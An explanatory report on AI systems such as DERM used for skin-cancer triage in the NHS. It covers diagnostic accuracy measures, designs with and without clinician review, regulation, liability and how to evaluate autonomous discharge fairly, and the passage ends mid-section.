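# Human review and autonomous use of AI in skin-cancer triage: designs, evidence and evaluation

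## Skin-cancer triage and the numbers used to judge it

Skin-cancer triage means sorting people who have a suspicious mole, lump or sore by how urgently they need a specialist, or whether they need one at all. In England a GP sorts patients first, and a hospital dermatology team then sorts those the GP refers, often from photographs. Some NHS hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of this second stage. The software analyses a magnified photograph of the lesion and puts it either in a group that a dermatologist must assess or in a group that can leave the urgent queue. In some hospitals a clinician reviews the case before the patient hears anything, while others discharge the patient on the software's result alone. Phone apps give a result directly to whoever took the picture, without involving a hospital.

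### Three cancers

Basal cell carcinoma (BCC) is by far the most common skin cancer. England had over 155,000 new BCCs in 2018, about 72% of all skin cancers, compared with around 45,000 squamous cell carcinomas (SCCs) and 15,000 melanomas (NHS England, *Implementing a timed skin cancer diagnostic pathway*, 2022).

The order of danger is the reverse, with melanoma the most dangerous and BCC the least. Melanoma can spread quickly, and survival depends heavily on the stage at which doctors find it. According to Cancer Research UK's *Managing suspected skin cancer in primary care*, almost everyone with a stage 1 melanoma survives five years, but only about 7 in 10 do at stage 3. SCC can also spread, though patients generally do well if doctors diagnose it early. BCC rarely spreads and causes harm by growing where it is.

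The harm from a missed case depends on the type of cancer. A melanoma that a small operation could have treated may become fatal if the patient is falsely reassured. A missed BCC will more likely mean a later and larger operation. The English rules reflect this difference. NICE's *Quality statement 2* (2016) reserves the urgent suspected cancer pathway for suspected melanoma, SCC and rare skin cancers. Treatment of BCC falls outside the national waiting-time targets, although GPs should still refer high-risk BCCs urgently.

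BCCs still turn up on the urgent pathway, and a single count of "missed cancers" combines them with melanomas. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on DERM, the system from the British company Skin Analytics that produced most of the NHS data. The review was publicly funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research. Trial data suggested that DERM, used alone, would discharge around 1% of people with a malignant lesion. Most of those lesions were BCCs, but readers who see only the 1% figure will probably assume they were melanomas. Missing a BCC still has consequences. Walton and colleagues criticised the company's economic model for building in disincentives to diagnose and treat BCC correctly, and proposed an alternative that follows these patients through to recurrence.

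### From the GP to the biopsy

A GP can use a weighted checklist to assess a pigmented lesion. Change in size, irregular shape and irregular colour score two points each. A diameter of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one each. Three points are enough for an urgent referral, so a mole that has grown and begun to itch qualifies. The NHS then has 28 days from the referral to tell the patient whether they have cancer.

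Historically, every such patient went straight to a face-to-face appointment with a consultant. In 2022 the NHS introduced a teledermatology route, in which a dermatologist assesses images and may never meet the patient. A nurse, healthcare assistant or clinical photographer takes the pictures. NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap* suggests one image to locate the lesion and close-ups with and without a measuring scale. It treats dermoscopy, which is viewing or photographing the skin through a magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface, as essential on the urgent pathway. The dermatologist reads the images alongside the referral form and then reassures the patient, books surgery or asks to see the lesion in person. A dermatologist working from images cannot feel the lesion or notice others that were not photographed.

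In one of NHS England's worked examples, a patient is referred on 1 October. A dermatologist reads the images on 4 October, finds an atypical mole and sees the patient in clinic on 10 October. Melanoma remains possible, so the dermatologist arranges to cut out the whole lesion. The 28-day clock stops at this decision to treat, although the patient will not know whether the lesion was cancer until a pathologist has examined the tissue. If a doctor takes only a small sample (a biopsy) to find out whether a lesion is cancer, the clock runs until the patient gets the result. In another example, the images show a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, and the dermatology team tells the patient on 10 October without a clinic visit.

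AI triage is aimed at patients referred urgently for something that turns out to be harmless. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, estimates that there are 1.2 million dermatology referrals a year in the UK, that about 60% are urgent, and that only 6% of the urgent ones prove to be skin cancer. A 2021 national review found 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies. Urgent appointments for harmless conditions mean that people with painful ones, such as psoriasis, wait longer.

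The 6% figure is approximate, and monthly counts give slightly lower percentages. NHS England's *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026) lists 3,469 people diagnosed with cancer and 58,070 with cancer ruled out, or 5.6% with cancer. The July figures in NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025) give 5.2%. It is also unclear which cancers the 6% includes. O’Neill, Sharma and Shahidullah (2024), in *Do suspected cancer pathway referrals to dermatology meet the NICE criteria*, take it to mean melanoma or SCC only, while the teledermatology roadmap puts those two cancers at about 8%. If BCCs are additional, the share of referrals with any skin cancer must be higher. In NHS England's 2022 guidance, the share of urgent referrals without cancer ranges from 81% to 98% between cancer alliances, the regional bodies that coordinate cancer services.

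About a third of patients with SCC or melanoma do not arrive by urgent referral, so no tool on the urgent-referral pathway, however good, can assess their lesions early enough to speed up their care.

### From photograph to score

An image classifier is a program fitted to many labelled pictures so that it can label new ones. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes one that began as a neural network trained to sort 1.28 million everyday images into 1,000 kinds of object. It was then retrained on roughly 127,000 labelled pictures of skin. The program resizes a new photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, passes the pixel values through layers of numerical weights and produces a probability for each of 757 narrow disease classes. Adding the probabilities of all the melanoma classes gives the probability of melanoma,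 and adding those of a wider group of cancers gives the probability of malignancy, P.

To turn the score P into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold t, and the system then flags every lesion for which P ≥ t. At t = 0 it flags everything, so it misses no cancer and saves no work. With t close to 1 it clears nearly everything, including cancers. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, one for missed cancers and one for false alarms, and varying t from 0 to 1 traces a curve of the pairs the classifier can achieve. A better classifier has a curve with fewer missed cancers at the same false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its existing curve, so a claim of improved cancer detection means little unless the change in false alarms is also known. The choice of t depends on how many unnecessary appointments a hospital will accept to find one more cancer,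 which cannot be determined from the images. Systems that output a diagnosis involve a similar choice. For example, DERM picks the more severe label when a lesion has features of two diagnoses.

The 2017 result became famous because Esteva and colleagues compared their algorithm's sensitivity-specificity curve with at least 21 dermatologists, who looked at the same images and chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. Most of the dermatologists did worse than the curve. The test conditions were quite different from those in a clinic. One set had 65 cancers and 70 benign lesions, and another had 33 melanomas and 97 ordinary moles. Every lesion had a biopsy result, and the researchers had removed blurred pictures. They called for evaluation in real practice, but products arrived faster than the evaluations did. When NHS England wrote its teledermatology roadmap, over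 60 skin-cancer AI products were on sale in the UK, many with little independently verifiable evidence, and a consultant still reviewed every case at the hospitals then using AI. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* counts patients from 2020. In May 2025 NICE recommended the company's product, DERM, for NHS use under conditions while further evidence is collected. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI skin cancer detection system for NHS use* gives the period as three years. NICE left the recommendations unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

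### Ten thousand referrals

Nearly every study of these systems uses four measures, which are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same invented group of patients. In this example, 10,000 patients are urgently referred with one lesion each, and 600 of the lesions are cancers. The AI has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the cancers, and a specificity of 70%, meaning it clears 70% of the lesions that are not cancer. These values are close to the 96.1% and 65.4% that Walton and colleagues found by pooling data Skin Analytics had supplied on DERM.

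| | Cancer | Not cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the lesion | 570 | 2,820 | 3,390 |
| AI clears the lesion | 30 | 6,580 | 6,610 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity (570 out of 600) and specificity (6,580 out of 9,400) come from the columns, which group lesions by whether they are really cancer, something nobody knows at the time of triage. The other two measures come from the rows, which group lesions by the AI's answer. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, here 570 out of 3,390, or about 17%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared lesions that are not cancer, here 6,580 out of 6,610, or 99.5%.

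An NPV of 99.5% is a poor measure of how much the software helps, because most people in this group don't have cancer. If the hospital discharged all 10,000 people without examining anyone, the NPV would still be 94%, because 9,400 of them don't have cancer. A fairer test is to compare the AI with discharging the same number of people, 6,610, at random. About 397 of the people discharged at random would have cancer, compared with 30 of those discharged using the AI, so the software is clearly useful.

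This matters because suppliers often quote NPV. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues reported an NPV of 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. (Class III is the highest risk class in European device regulation, and Skin Analytics says its product is the only skin-cancer AI certified at that level.) The melanoma figure is higher partly because melanoma is rarer. If 150 of the 600 cancers in the cohort were melanomas, discharging everybody would give an NPV of 98.5% for melanoma.

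The predictive values also depend on how common cancer is among the patients, even when the software stays the same. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant and 2% of referrals are cancer, as in the lowest English area, the NPV is above 99.8% and the PPV is about 6%. At 19%, the other end of the English range, the NPV falls to 98.4% and the PPV rises to 43%. A hospital therefore cannot simply use another hospital's predictive values. Cancer prevalence also matters when interpreting the finding that around 1% of all people assessed by DERM would be discharged with a cancer, compared with 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%, in the cohort here. At 95% sensitivity, a rate of 1% would require about one person in five to have cancer, far more than in the official figures for urgent referrals.

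NPV also barely reflects workload. Skin Analytics' economic model, as NICE describes it, assumed a specificity of 42% on the basis of real-world data. In the cohort, lowering specificity from 70% to 42% reduces the NPV only from 99.5% to 99.2% but raises the number of flagged patients from 3,390 to 6,022. The clinic would lose much of the benefit of the higher specificity.

The effect of lowering the threshold can be worked out from the same table. If this raises sensitivity to 98% and cuts specificity to 50%, the AI misses 12 cancers instead of 30 and raises 4,700 false alarms instead of 2,820. It finds 18 more cancers but causes 1,880 more unnecessary assessments, a little over 100 for each extra cancer. Whether this is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the 18 are melanomas or BCCs, which can't be determined from overall sensitivity. Sensitivity can differ widely between cancer types.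 In *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a preprint covering 37 systematic reviews, Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026) cite one review of AI for primary care with sensitivities of 84% for melanoma and BCC but 60% for SCC. For DERM, Walton and colleagues found similar accuracy for melanoma or SCC and for all cancers together. Only 13 of the preprint's 37 reviews gave a PPV and only 8 an NPV, so a hospital manager who wants these figures will often have to calculate them.

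In real data, the 30 is the least reliable number in the table. Filling in the columns requires a reference standard, which is a method of establishing what each lesion was. For a lesion that a surgeon removes, a pathologist provides it. Surgeons rarely remove lesions that look harmless, so studies rely on clinical opinion for those. In one of the main DERM studies, the reference standard for each unbiopsied lesion was a single dermatologist's opinion, which NICE noted with some concern.

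A clinician who rechecks every lesion the AI has cleared will look at about 220 for each cancer the AI missed, and will presumably call back some people who had nothing wrong. A clinician who instead decides each case with the AI's answer on the screen may follow that answer when it is wrong. Both arrangements take time from the dermatology service, whose shortage of time was the reason for buying the software. A hospital choosing between them needs to know what a human reviewer adds to the AI, what the drawbacks are, and under what conditions.

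## Five ways to divide the decision between AI, clinician and patient

The riskiest step in a triage pathway is telling a patient that a suspicious lesion doesn't need a specialist. If this is wrong, nobody may look at the lesion again until it has grown, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment where the specialist will usually correct the mistake. The five designs in use differ mainly in who gives the all-clear and which lesions a clinician sees first.

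| Design | Who gives the all-clear | Which lesions a clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice | The clinician | All of them |
| AI sorting with a second read | A clinician, after the AI has proposed it | All of them, as images |
| Autonomous discharge | The AI | Those the AI flags |
| App with a clinician behind it | The AI, in the products described here | Those the AI flags |
| App alone | The AI | None, unless the patient books an appointment |

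Skin Analytics permits all five designs for DERM, so two hospitals that use it may run different ones and give their patients quite different protection.

### A clinician decides with AI advice

In this design, the clinician examines the lesion, runs the AI, looks at the result and decides. DermaSensor, a handheld American device for family doctors, works this way. It measures optical properties of the skin, whereas the other products in this section analyse photographs. It gives one of two results. According to Dermatology Times' *FDA clears DermaSensor device for skin cancer detection*, "Investigate Further" means the doctor should refer the patient to a dermatologist, and "Monitor" means there is no immediate need for a referral.

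The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in January 2024. The indication, which DermaSensor reproduces on its website, limits its use to patients aged 40 or over and physicians who are not dermatologists. The physician must already find the lesion suspicious, so the device is not meant for screening, and its result may not be the sole criterion for a diagnosis. The FDA's *DEN230008* (2024) also excludes lesions that suggest a rare skin cancer, because nobody has tested the device on them. The FDA calls this type of device "adjunctive", meaning it adds to an assessment the doctor is already making.

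The doctor can overrule the device in either direction, and nobody can overrule the doctor. A melanoma that the doctor doesn't find suspicious never reaches the device. The doctor can also miss a melanoma by dropping a planned referral because the device shows "Monitor". That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. This device will more often push the doctor towards referral. Its specificity was 32.5% in the blinded study that Dermatology Times reports, so it showed "Investigate Further" for about two in three harmless lesions.

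### The AI sorts and a clinician checks the discharges

DERM with a second read is the main example. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) gives the fullest public account of the procedure. The consultancy Edge Health wrote this white paper when 19 NHS sites were using DERM.

A GP refers the patient, who goes to a photography hub. Staff there check whether the lesion is suitable for the DERM software. Lesions are unsuitable if they are open or ulcerated, under a nail, on the palms, soles or genitals, or behind hair, a tattoo or a scar. The patient reads a leaflet and signs a consent form. If the patient refuses or the lesion is unsuitable, the staff still take the photographs, and a hospital dermatologist reads them as usual. For everyone else, the software produces an answer in less than 20 seconds, but the hub staff do not pass it on.

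According to Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026) for version 5.0, DERM checks that the picture shows skin and is of the right type, then checks for blur and darkness before analysing the lesion. If it cannot return a result, the patient goes to a clinician. In 2025 this happened with just under 2% of 117,824 lesions, most often because staff could not get a dermoscopic image.

To pick the more severe label, DERM ranks melanoma first, followed by SCC, BCC, Bowen's disease (a very early SCC confined to the surface layer) and actinic keratosis (a patch of sun damage that can turn into SCC). Each condition has its own threshold, and by default the company aims to catch 95% of melanomas and SCCs and 90% of the other three. "Possible" means that fewer than 30% of lesions with that label turn out to have the condition, and "probable" means that more than 30% do. Most lesions labelled "possible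 melanoma" are therefore not melanomas.

Every suspicious label leads to a dermatologist, so mistaking one cancer for another does little harm at this stage. In Edge Health's analysis of 33,693 lesions, DERM failed to label 59 melanomas as melanoma. It gave 19 of them another suspicious label, so they still went to a dermatologist. The second read matters for the other 40, which DERM did not flag.

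A dermatologist at the hospital reviews every lesion that DERM flags and may still discharge the patient. DERM cannot discharge a patient by itself. Lesions it labels benign go to a second reader, who in 2024 was a consultant dermatologist under contract to Skin Analytics. If the second reader agrees with DERM, the patient leaves the urgent pathway. If not, the hospital's dermatologist makes the decision and may still discharge the patient.

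NICE gives the price of Skin Analytics' second read as £17 a case, on top of £30 for DERM's assessment. The company engages the people who check its software, which is slightly awkward, and a hospital would be wise to review some of the agreed discharges itself. At one of the three services that Edge Health interviewed, dermatologists examined the images of all benign lesions, and another service reviewed a proportion of benign and malignant ones.

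If a melanoma looks harmless to both the software and the second reader, nobody else in this design is placed to catch it. The two checks are also less independent than they appear, because the second reader works from images taken at the same visit and can see DERM's diagnosis. If the hub photographed the wrong mole, both may assess it correctly while the melanoma goes unexamined.

### The AI discharges and clinicians see only flagged cases

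Autonomous discharge removes the clinician's second read from that procedure. When DERM labels a lesion benign, the hospital's computer system can send the discharge letter without a clinician looking at the images. Skin Analytics presents this as the primary use of DERM, and the second read as an option for organisations whose own governance rules require one.

NHS England is more cautious. In *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, it advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use once they are confident in how the pathway runs locally. It also wants a second read for patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years of evidence collection that NICE has set. Meanwhile, autonomous use is spreading. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts (the bodies that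 run hospitals) in the South East of England are due to start using DERM from this autumn.

The hospital's dermatologists can still overrule DERM when it flags a lesion, but nobody can overrule an all-clear before it reaches the patient. After that, the safeguard depends on the patient seeking another review. Discharge letters therefore carry safety-netting advice on what changes to look out for and when to come back, though this is a lot to expect of a letter whose main message is that nothing is wrong. Skin Analytics' example wording recommends self-monitoring and another GP review if the lesion changes or the patient remains concerned, but each hospital is responsible for its own letter.

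DERM does not use the patient's age, the lesion's location on the body or whether it has changed. A GP may have referred the patient because the mole had grown. DERM could therefore give the all-clear to a fast-growing melanoma that looks ordinary, whereas a dermatologist with the referral form would know about the growth. DERM also has no label for rare cancers such as Merkel cell carcinoma. It may flag one as something else, but the hospital cannot rely on that, and without a second read no clinician has a chance to recognise the cancer.

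### A patient-facing app with a clinician behind it

SkinVision is a Dutch app that anyone over 18 can download. According to SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), the user marks the spot on a body map and points the phone at it, and the app takes the photograph when the lesion is in focus. The user then reports any itching, bleeding, change or infection. If the result is high-risk, the app advises the user to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks. If it is low-risk and the user has no symptoms, the app advises checking the skin again within three months. If it is low-risk but the user has reported symptoms, the company sends a personalised recommendation in the following days.

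SkinVision's panel of dermatologists reviews the opposite group of cases from DERM's second readers. The panel assesses only photographs in which the AI has indicated a risk of skin cancer, so it can correct a false alarm but cannot find a melanoma that the AI has rated low-risk. The user can overrule a low-risk result by going to a doctor, and SkinVision encourages anyone in doubt to do so.

DERM Zero is in effect a form of autonomous discharge that needs no dermoscope and can happen before a GP has seen the lesion. Skin Analytics (2026) announced it in June as a version of DERM for ordinary smartphones, which healthcare providers can offer in GP surgeries, pharmacies and other community settings. The user photographs the location of the mole and then takes a close-up. Within seconds the app returns either "no further action" or a referral into the provider's specialist pathway. The company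 advertises the lack of a second review by a clinician as an advantage over existing skin-check apps.

Leaving out the dermoscope appears to cause many more false alarms. In Skin Analytics' unpublished data on version 5.0, sensitivity for skin cancer was about 98% with or without dermoscopic images, but the share of benign lesions that DERM cleared fell from 77.5% with dermoscopic images alone to 51.1% with ordinary photographs alone. Among the 9,400 harmless lesions in the earlier example, that would raise false alarms from about 2,100 to about 4,600. The company tells hospitals to use ordinary photographs alone only if patients have no access to dermoscopic imaging or the lesion is too large for it. DERM Zero presumably depends on this photograph-only mode. Its users may also be less likely to have cancer than patients referred urgently by a GP, in which case an even larger share of its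 flags will be false.

### A patient-facing app alone

In the last design, the patient takes the photograph, reads the result and decides what to do. Skinive (2025) sells such an app and describes it as "for informational purposes only" and not a diagnostic tool.

DERM can now work this way too. For version 5.0, Skin Analytics allowed patients to take the pictures but did not intend them to use the results. For version 5.1, Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026) permit direct use as a "self-check tool" that helps people decide whether to see a professional. These instructions apply in the UK and the EU, according to Skin Analytics' *DERM medical device resource for patients*. In the company's example of a harmless result, the patient reads that the area has features consistent with seborrhoeic keratosis and that no appointment is recommended. The safety-netting advice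 is to seek help if the lesion changes in size, shape or colour, hurts, bleeds or still worries the patient. For a result of suspected melanoma or SCC, the advice is to have an urgent appointment, ideally within one to two weeks.

The patient has the final say on either result, so nobody else is placed to catch a false all-clear or notice if the patient ignores a correct warning. A patient whom DERM flags in a hospital pathway is already in the queue for a dermatologist, but an app user still has to join one.

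The patient also has to do the work of the photography hub. Skin Analytics tells people not to use DERM on a lesion that is oozing or bleeding and to see a professional instead. Oozing is on the GP's checklist for urgent referral, so the app cannot help some of the people with most reason to worry, and they will only find out if they read the instructions. A user may also keep taking pictures until a reassuring answer appears, which Skin Analytics tells patients not to do. SkinVision acknowledges that photographs of one spot taken in quick succession can produce different results, and tells users to see a professional when that happens.

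### What regulators allow

Medical devices fall into risk classes from I up to III. Since February 2024, NHS England has required AI that makes autonomous diagnostic decisions to have either a class IIa UKCA mark or a class III CE mark. UKCA is the British mark and CE is the European one, which Britain accepts until June 2030. The two marks follow different classification rules, so a product with a class III CE mark is not necessarily more dangerous than one with a class IIa UKCA mark. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2024) put version 4 of DERM in class IIa, and the product now has a class III CE mark.

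Autonomous use requires both a suitable device class and a manufacturer's stated purpose that covers it. NHS England's white paper listed Moleanalyzer pro, which helps professionals recognise melanoma, as a class IIa CE device without approval for autonomous use. It listed SkinVision as class I, but that entry looks out of date. SkinVision's current instructions show a CE mark with the number of a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies devices, whereas manufacturers of ordinary class I software certify it themselves. Skinive's class I label suggests that it did so.

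In the United States, DermaSensor is a class II device. An FDA order (2026), in force since 24 April, moved melanoma-detection devices from class III to class II and again described them as adjunctive. The change makes such devices easier to bring to market but does not let them replace the doctor's decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to disregard its output or stop it. The people in charge must also stay aware of the danger of automation bias. The article does not require a clinician to look at every case, so a hospital could probably comply while discharging patients autonomously, provided that someone monitors the results and can suspend the system. These duties have been postponed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices,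 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not govern English hospitals, but it will matter to British companies that sell in the EU.

DERM has a consent form because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a computer makes alone. According to the white paper, patients who do not agree to an automated decision should keep the ordinary route, in which a hospital dermatologist reviews their case.

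### Who answers for a missed cancer

When AI only gives advice, the clinician who makes the decision will normally be accountable for it. The FDA's wording for DermaSensor also suggests this, because doctors who are not allowed to rely on the device alone can hardly put all the blame for a wrong decision on it.

NHS England's white paper divided responsibility for each DERM case according to who had reviewed it. A contracted dermatologist is responsible for their second read and has personal indemnity insurance. The trust is responsible for patients whom its own staff assess, remotely or in person. Skin Analytics' indemnity cover applies when the AI alone made the decision. This was advice for future cases, because no dispute had arisen by July 2024.

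The company's 2026 instructions are hard to reconcile with the last part of that scheme. Skin Analytics makes the hospital's "Pathway Responsible Owner" responsible for deciding how to manage a patient on the basis of DERM's output, and states at the front that it accepts no responsibility for damages resulting from use of the software. This disclaimer may offer little protection against a claim by an injured patient, and the company's contract with the trust may assign liability differently. Still, a trust that drops the second read loses the one clinician who was personally answerable for each all-clear. Before dropping it, the trust should find out in writing whose insurer will pay damages, as should any pharmacy or GP surgery that offers DERM Zero.

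App users are in the weakest legal position. SkinVision and Skin Analytics both warn them that the result is not a diagnosis and that the software can miss a cancer. A user whose melanoma was missed would probably have to bring a claim against the manufacturer and argue that the product was defective despite those warnings. SkinVision's dermatologists are unlikely to be at fault for a photograph that was rated low-risk and never shown to them.

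## How to compare supervised and autonomous use fairly

A hospital that uses DERM with a second read and is considering dropping the reviewer needs to know how many more cancers it would miss and how much clinician time it would save. The main comparative studies of DERM don't answer this directly, because they compare the software with dermatologists rather than with the software plus a reviewer. They can still help, but only if the evaluator checks their methodological choices.

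### The comparator

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) uses two comparators, teledermatology without AI and an urgent face-to-face appointment. For a hospital that already has the AI, the right comparator for autonomous use is AI with a second read. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), updated in March 2026, NICE now asks for data on DERM used both with and without a reviewer.

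Comparing AI with face-to-face care tends to overstate the savings from AI, because much of the saving comes from using photographs. In NHS England's white paper, Edge Health drew up an illustrative budget for an area of one million people and compared DERM with a service in which every patient sees a dermatologist in person. DERM with a second read came out £405,123 a year better, and DERM with autonomous discharge £874,014 better. Edge Health did not cost teledermatology alone, so it is unclear how much of the first figure is due to the AI. The difference between the two figures, about £469,000 a year, is the estimated gain from dropping the second read.

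Where a hospital already works from photographs, teledermatology alone is a fairer comparator, but its specificity is very uncertain. NICE cites estimates from 35%, in the DERM pilots, to 84.3%, in a Cochrane review. In the invented group of 10,000 referrals, teledermatology would flag about 6,100 of the 9,400 harmless lesions at the lower estimate and under 1,500 at the higher one. The AI in that example flagged 2,820, so it would more than halve the false alarms if the lower estimate is right and nearly double them if the higher one is. A hospital should therefore measure the specificity of its own teledermatology service before buying an AI system.

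### Lesions or patients

Suppose a patient has two moles photographed, and the AI clears a melanoma but flags the harmless mole next to it. A study that counts lesions records a missed melanoma, but one that counts patients does not, because the patient goes to a dermatologist, who will probably look at both. Edge Health found a similar situation with human reviewers, in which hospital dermatologists had marked for discharge four lesions that DERM labelled melanoma, and saw them in person only because the patients had another suspicious lesion.

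Counting patients rather than lesions tends to raise sensitivity but lowers specificity. A patient avoids the clinic only if the AI clears every lesion. At 70% specificity per lesion, someone with two harmless moles has about a 49% chance of avoiding the clinic, if the AI's errors on the two are independent.

The patient is a better main unit than the lesion for comparing pathways, because the decision to discharge applies to the whole person. Counting by patient can also include melanomas that nobody photographed, which lesion counts miss. Lesion counts are still useful for judging the software itself, but the usual formulas make their confidence intervals too narrow because moles on the same person are not independent observations.

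### The cancers nobody biopsied

Only about 26% of referrals led to a biopsy in the Skin Analytics data that Edge Health used. If the AI and a clinician both classify a lesion as harmless, it will rarely get a biopsy that could show they were wrong. This causes verification bias, which arises when the result of the test under study affects who gets the definitive test.

In the invented group, the AI clears 30 cancers along with 6,580 harmless lesions. If only 10 of those 30 cancers are ever diagnosed, the researchers will count 580 cancers in total and conclude that the AI caught 570 of them. Its sensitivity will appear to be 98.3% instead of 95%, and its NPV 99.8% instead of 99.5%, because nobody found the other 20.

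Leaving out the unbiopsied lesions still distorts the AI's measured accuracy. If surgeons biopsy 80% of the lesions the AI flags and 5% of those it clears, the biopsied lesions alone will give a sensitivity above 99% and a specificity of about 13%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Counting only known misses biases the comparison in favour of autonomous use. A second reader sends some lesions the AI cleared back to the hospital, surgeons biopsy some of those, and the AI's mistakes enter the data. Without the second reader, the same mistakes stay hidden unless the patient returns. A hospital that compares known misses before and after dropping the second read could therefore see its figures improve while its care gets worse.

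The evaluator has to search equally hard for cancers in both groups. In a consultation draft of its evidence plan, NICE considered three ways of establishing what the lesions were:

- An expert panel, working without the AI's answer, was its preferred method. A panel that sees only photographs will still miss whatever the camera missed.
- Arbitration, in which someone settles the cases where AI and teledermatology disagree, takes less work. However, a melanoma that both call harmless never reaches the arbitrator.
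- Follow-up can find some of those melanomas, but slowly. Edge Health identified 24 lesions that patients brought back after a dermatologist had discharged them, on average 16 months later, and it could not rule out that some had changed in the meantime.

Follow-up of discharged patients is also a weaker test than the biopsy that others receive, so some bias remains. Linking every patient to the national cancer registry, one of the data sources NICE suggests, would at least apply the same search to both groups.

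### Excluded lesions and useful outcomes

Roughly a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible for DERM, according to company data cited by NICE. The studies excluded 15.6% to 27.4% of lesions because of their characteristics. Discharge rates often cover only the remaining lesions. The AI in the invented group cleared 66% of lesions, but if a quarter of patients were ineligible, and cancer was equally common among them, it would clear only about half of all referrals.

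A fair comparison keeps patients who are ineligible for AI assessment in both groups and counts whatever care they received. Otherwise, only the teledermatologists' results include lesions on soles and under hair, which favors the AI.

Missed melanomas are the most important outcome. The evaluator should count them separately from BCCs and record their stage at eventual diagnosis.

NICE lists "time to diagnosis or discharge" as a single item, which can hide delays in diagnosing cancer. Autonomous discharge will almost certainly shorten this time, even when it wrongly discharges people who have cancer. The evaluator should also measure the time from referral to diagnosis among people who turn out to have cancer, including those whom the pathway first discharged.

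Reviewers can cause biopsies as well as prevent them. In Edge Health's analysis, 3.2% of benign lesions were biopsied after a second reader overruled DERM. The comparison also needs to count routine clinic visits as well as urgent ones. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients might move from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one, since people without cancer may still need a diagnosis and treatment. Counting only urgent appointments would make all of those moves look like avoided visits.

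### What each type of study can answer

| Study type | Question it can answer | AI reporting guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Image reader study | How well do clinicians and the AI classify a chosen set of pictures? | STARD-AI |
| Paired study | Which cancers does each method miss among the same lesions? | STARD-AI |
| Before-and-after study | How did appointments, biopsies and waits change after the switch? | DECIDE-AI, for early use in live care |
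| Randomised trial | Did the switch itself change what happened to patients? | CONSORT-AI |

The reporting guideline STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI is for early clinical evaluation of AI that supports decisions, and CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. The 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, notes that researchers had published much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms without an AI-specific guideline. CLEAR Derm, a dermatology checklist, covers how the test images relate to the clinic where the AI will be used. These guidelines make a study easier to judge, but a badly designed study can comply with every item.

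Reader studies are relatively cheap, but their conditions differ greatly from those of a working pathway. In the three reviews of AI assistance that Sollis and colleagues examined, every study used curated images. They also cite a review of 272 studies relevant to primary care, only about 2% of which tested the AI prospectively. A dermatologist who knows that no patient depends on the answer may also accept more or less risk than one who has to sign the discharge letter.

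In a paired study, both methods assess every lesion, so neither can do better by getting easier cases. A hospital that uses a second read already has part of the data, because it records DERM's answer and the reviewer's decision for each lesion DERM clears. But the reviewer has seen DERM's label, and a proper comparison needs a dermatologist who has not. Even with that dermatologist, a paired study can't show what patients do after an all-clear or whether GPs start referring more people.

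A before-and-after study can pick up such changes, along with everything else that changed in the same period. The urgent referral rate for skin cancer in England rose by 170% in ten years, and demand surges in summer, so comparing spring with autumn would be misleading. Hospitals that use AI are not typical, which weakens comparisons with hospitals that don't. Edge Health reported that three sites withdrew after starting DERM pilots, for reasons including staff shortages and poor engagement from GPs. If only the better-run services carry on, their results will make the AI look better than it would elsewhere. In its draft, NICE suggested a stepped-wedge design as the ideal. In this design, all the hospitals adopt the AI, but at different times, usually in random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

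NICE has since relaxed its requirements for evidence on accuracy. An earlier version of the plan included a paired study that compared AI alone with unassisted teledermatology and a reference standard. In March 2026 NICE moved comparative accuracy from "essential" evidence to evidence that "further supports" its decision, and the plan now proposes either a comparison between hospitals or a before-and-after study. It describes the existing evidence on comparative accuracy as good but indirect. Walton and colleagues had concluded in their review, published a month before the change, that the value of these technologies would remain uncertain without comparative evidence on accuracy. Their position seems stronger than NICE's, because neither of the proposed designs would show which cancers the AI cleared and a dermatologist would have caught.

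### How many cancers a trial needs

NICE noted that DERM-003 and DERM-005, the two main studies it used to compare DERM with dermatologists, did not test for equivalence. It was somewhat reassured that the confidence intervals overlapped, but overlapping intervals do not show that two methods are equally good.

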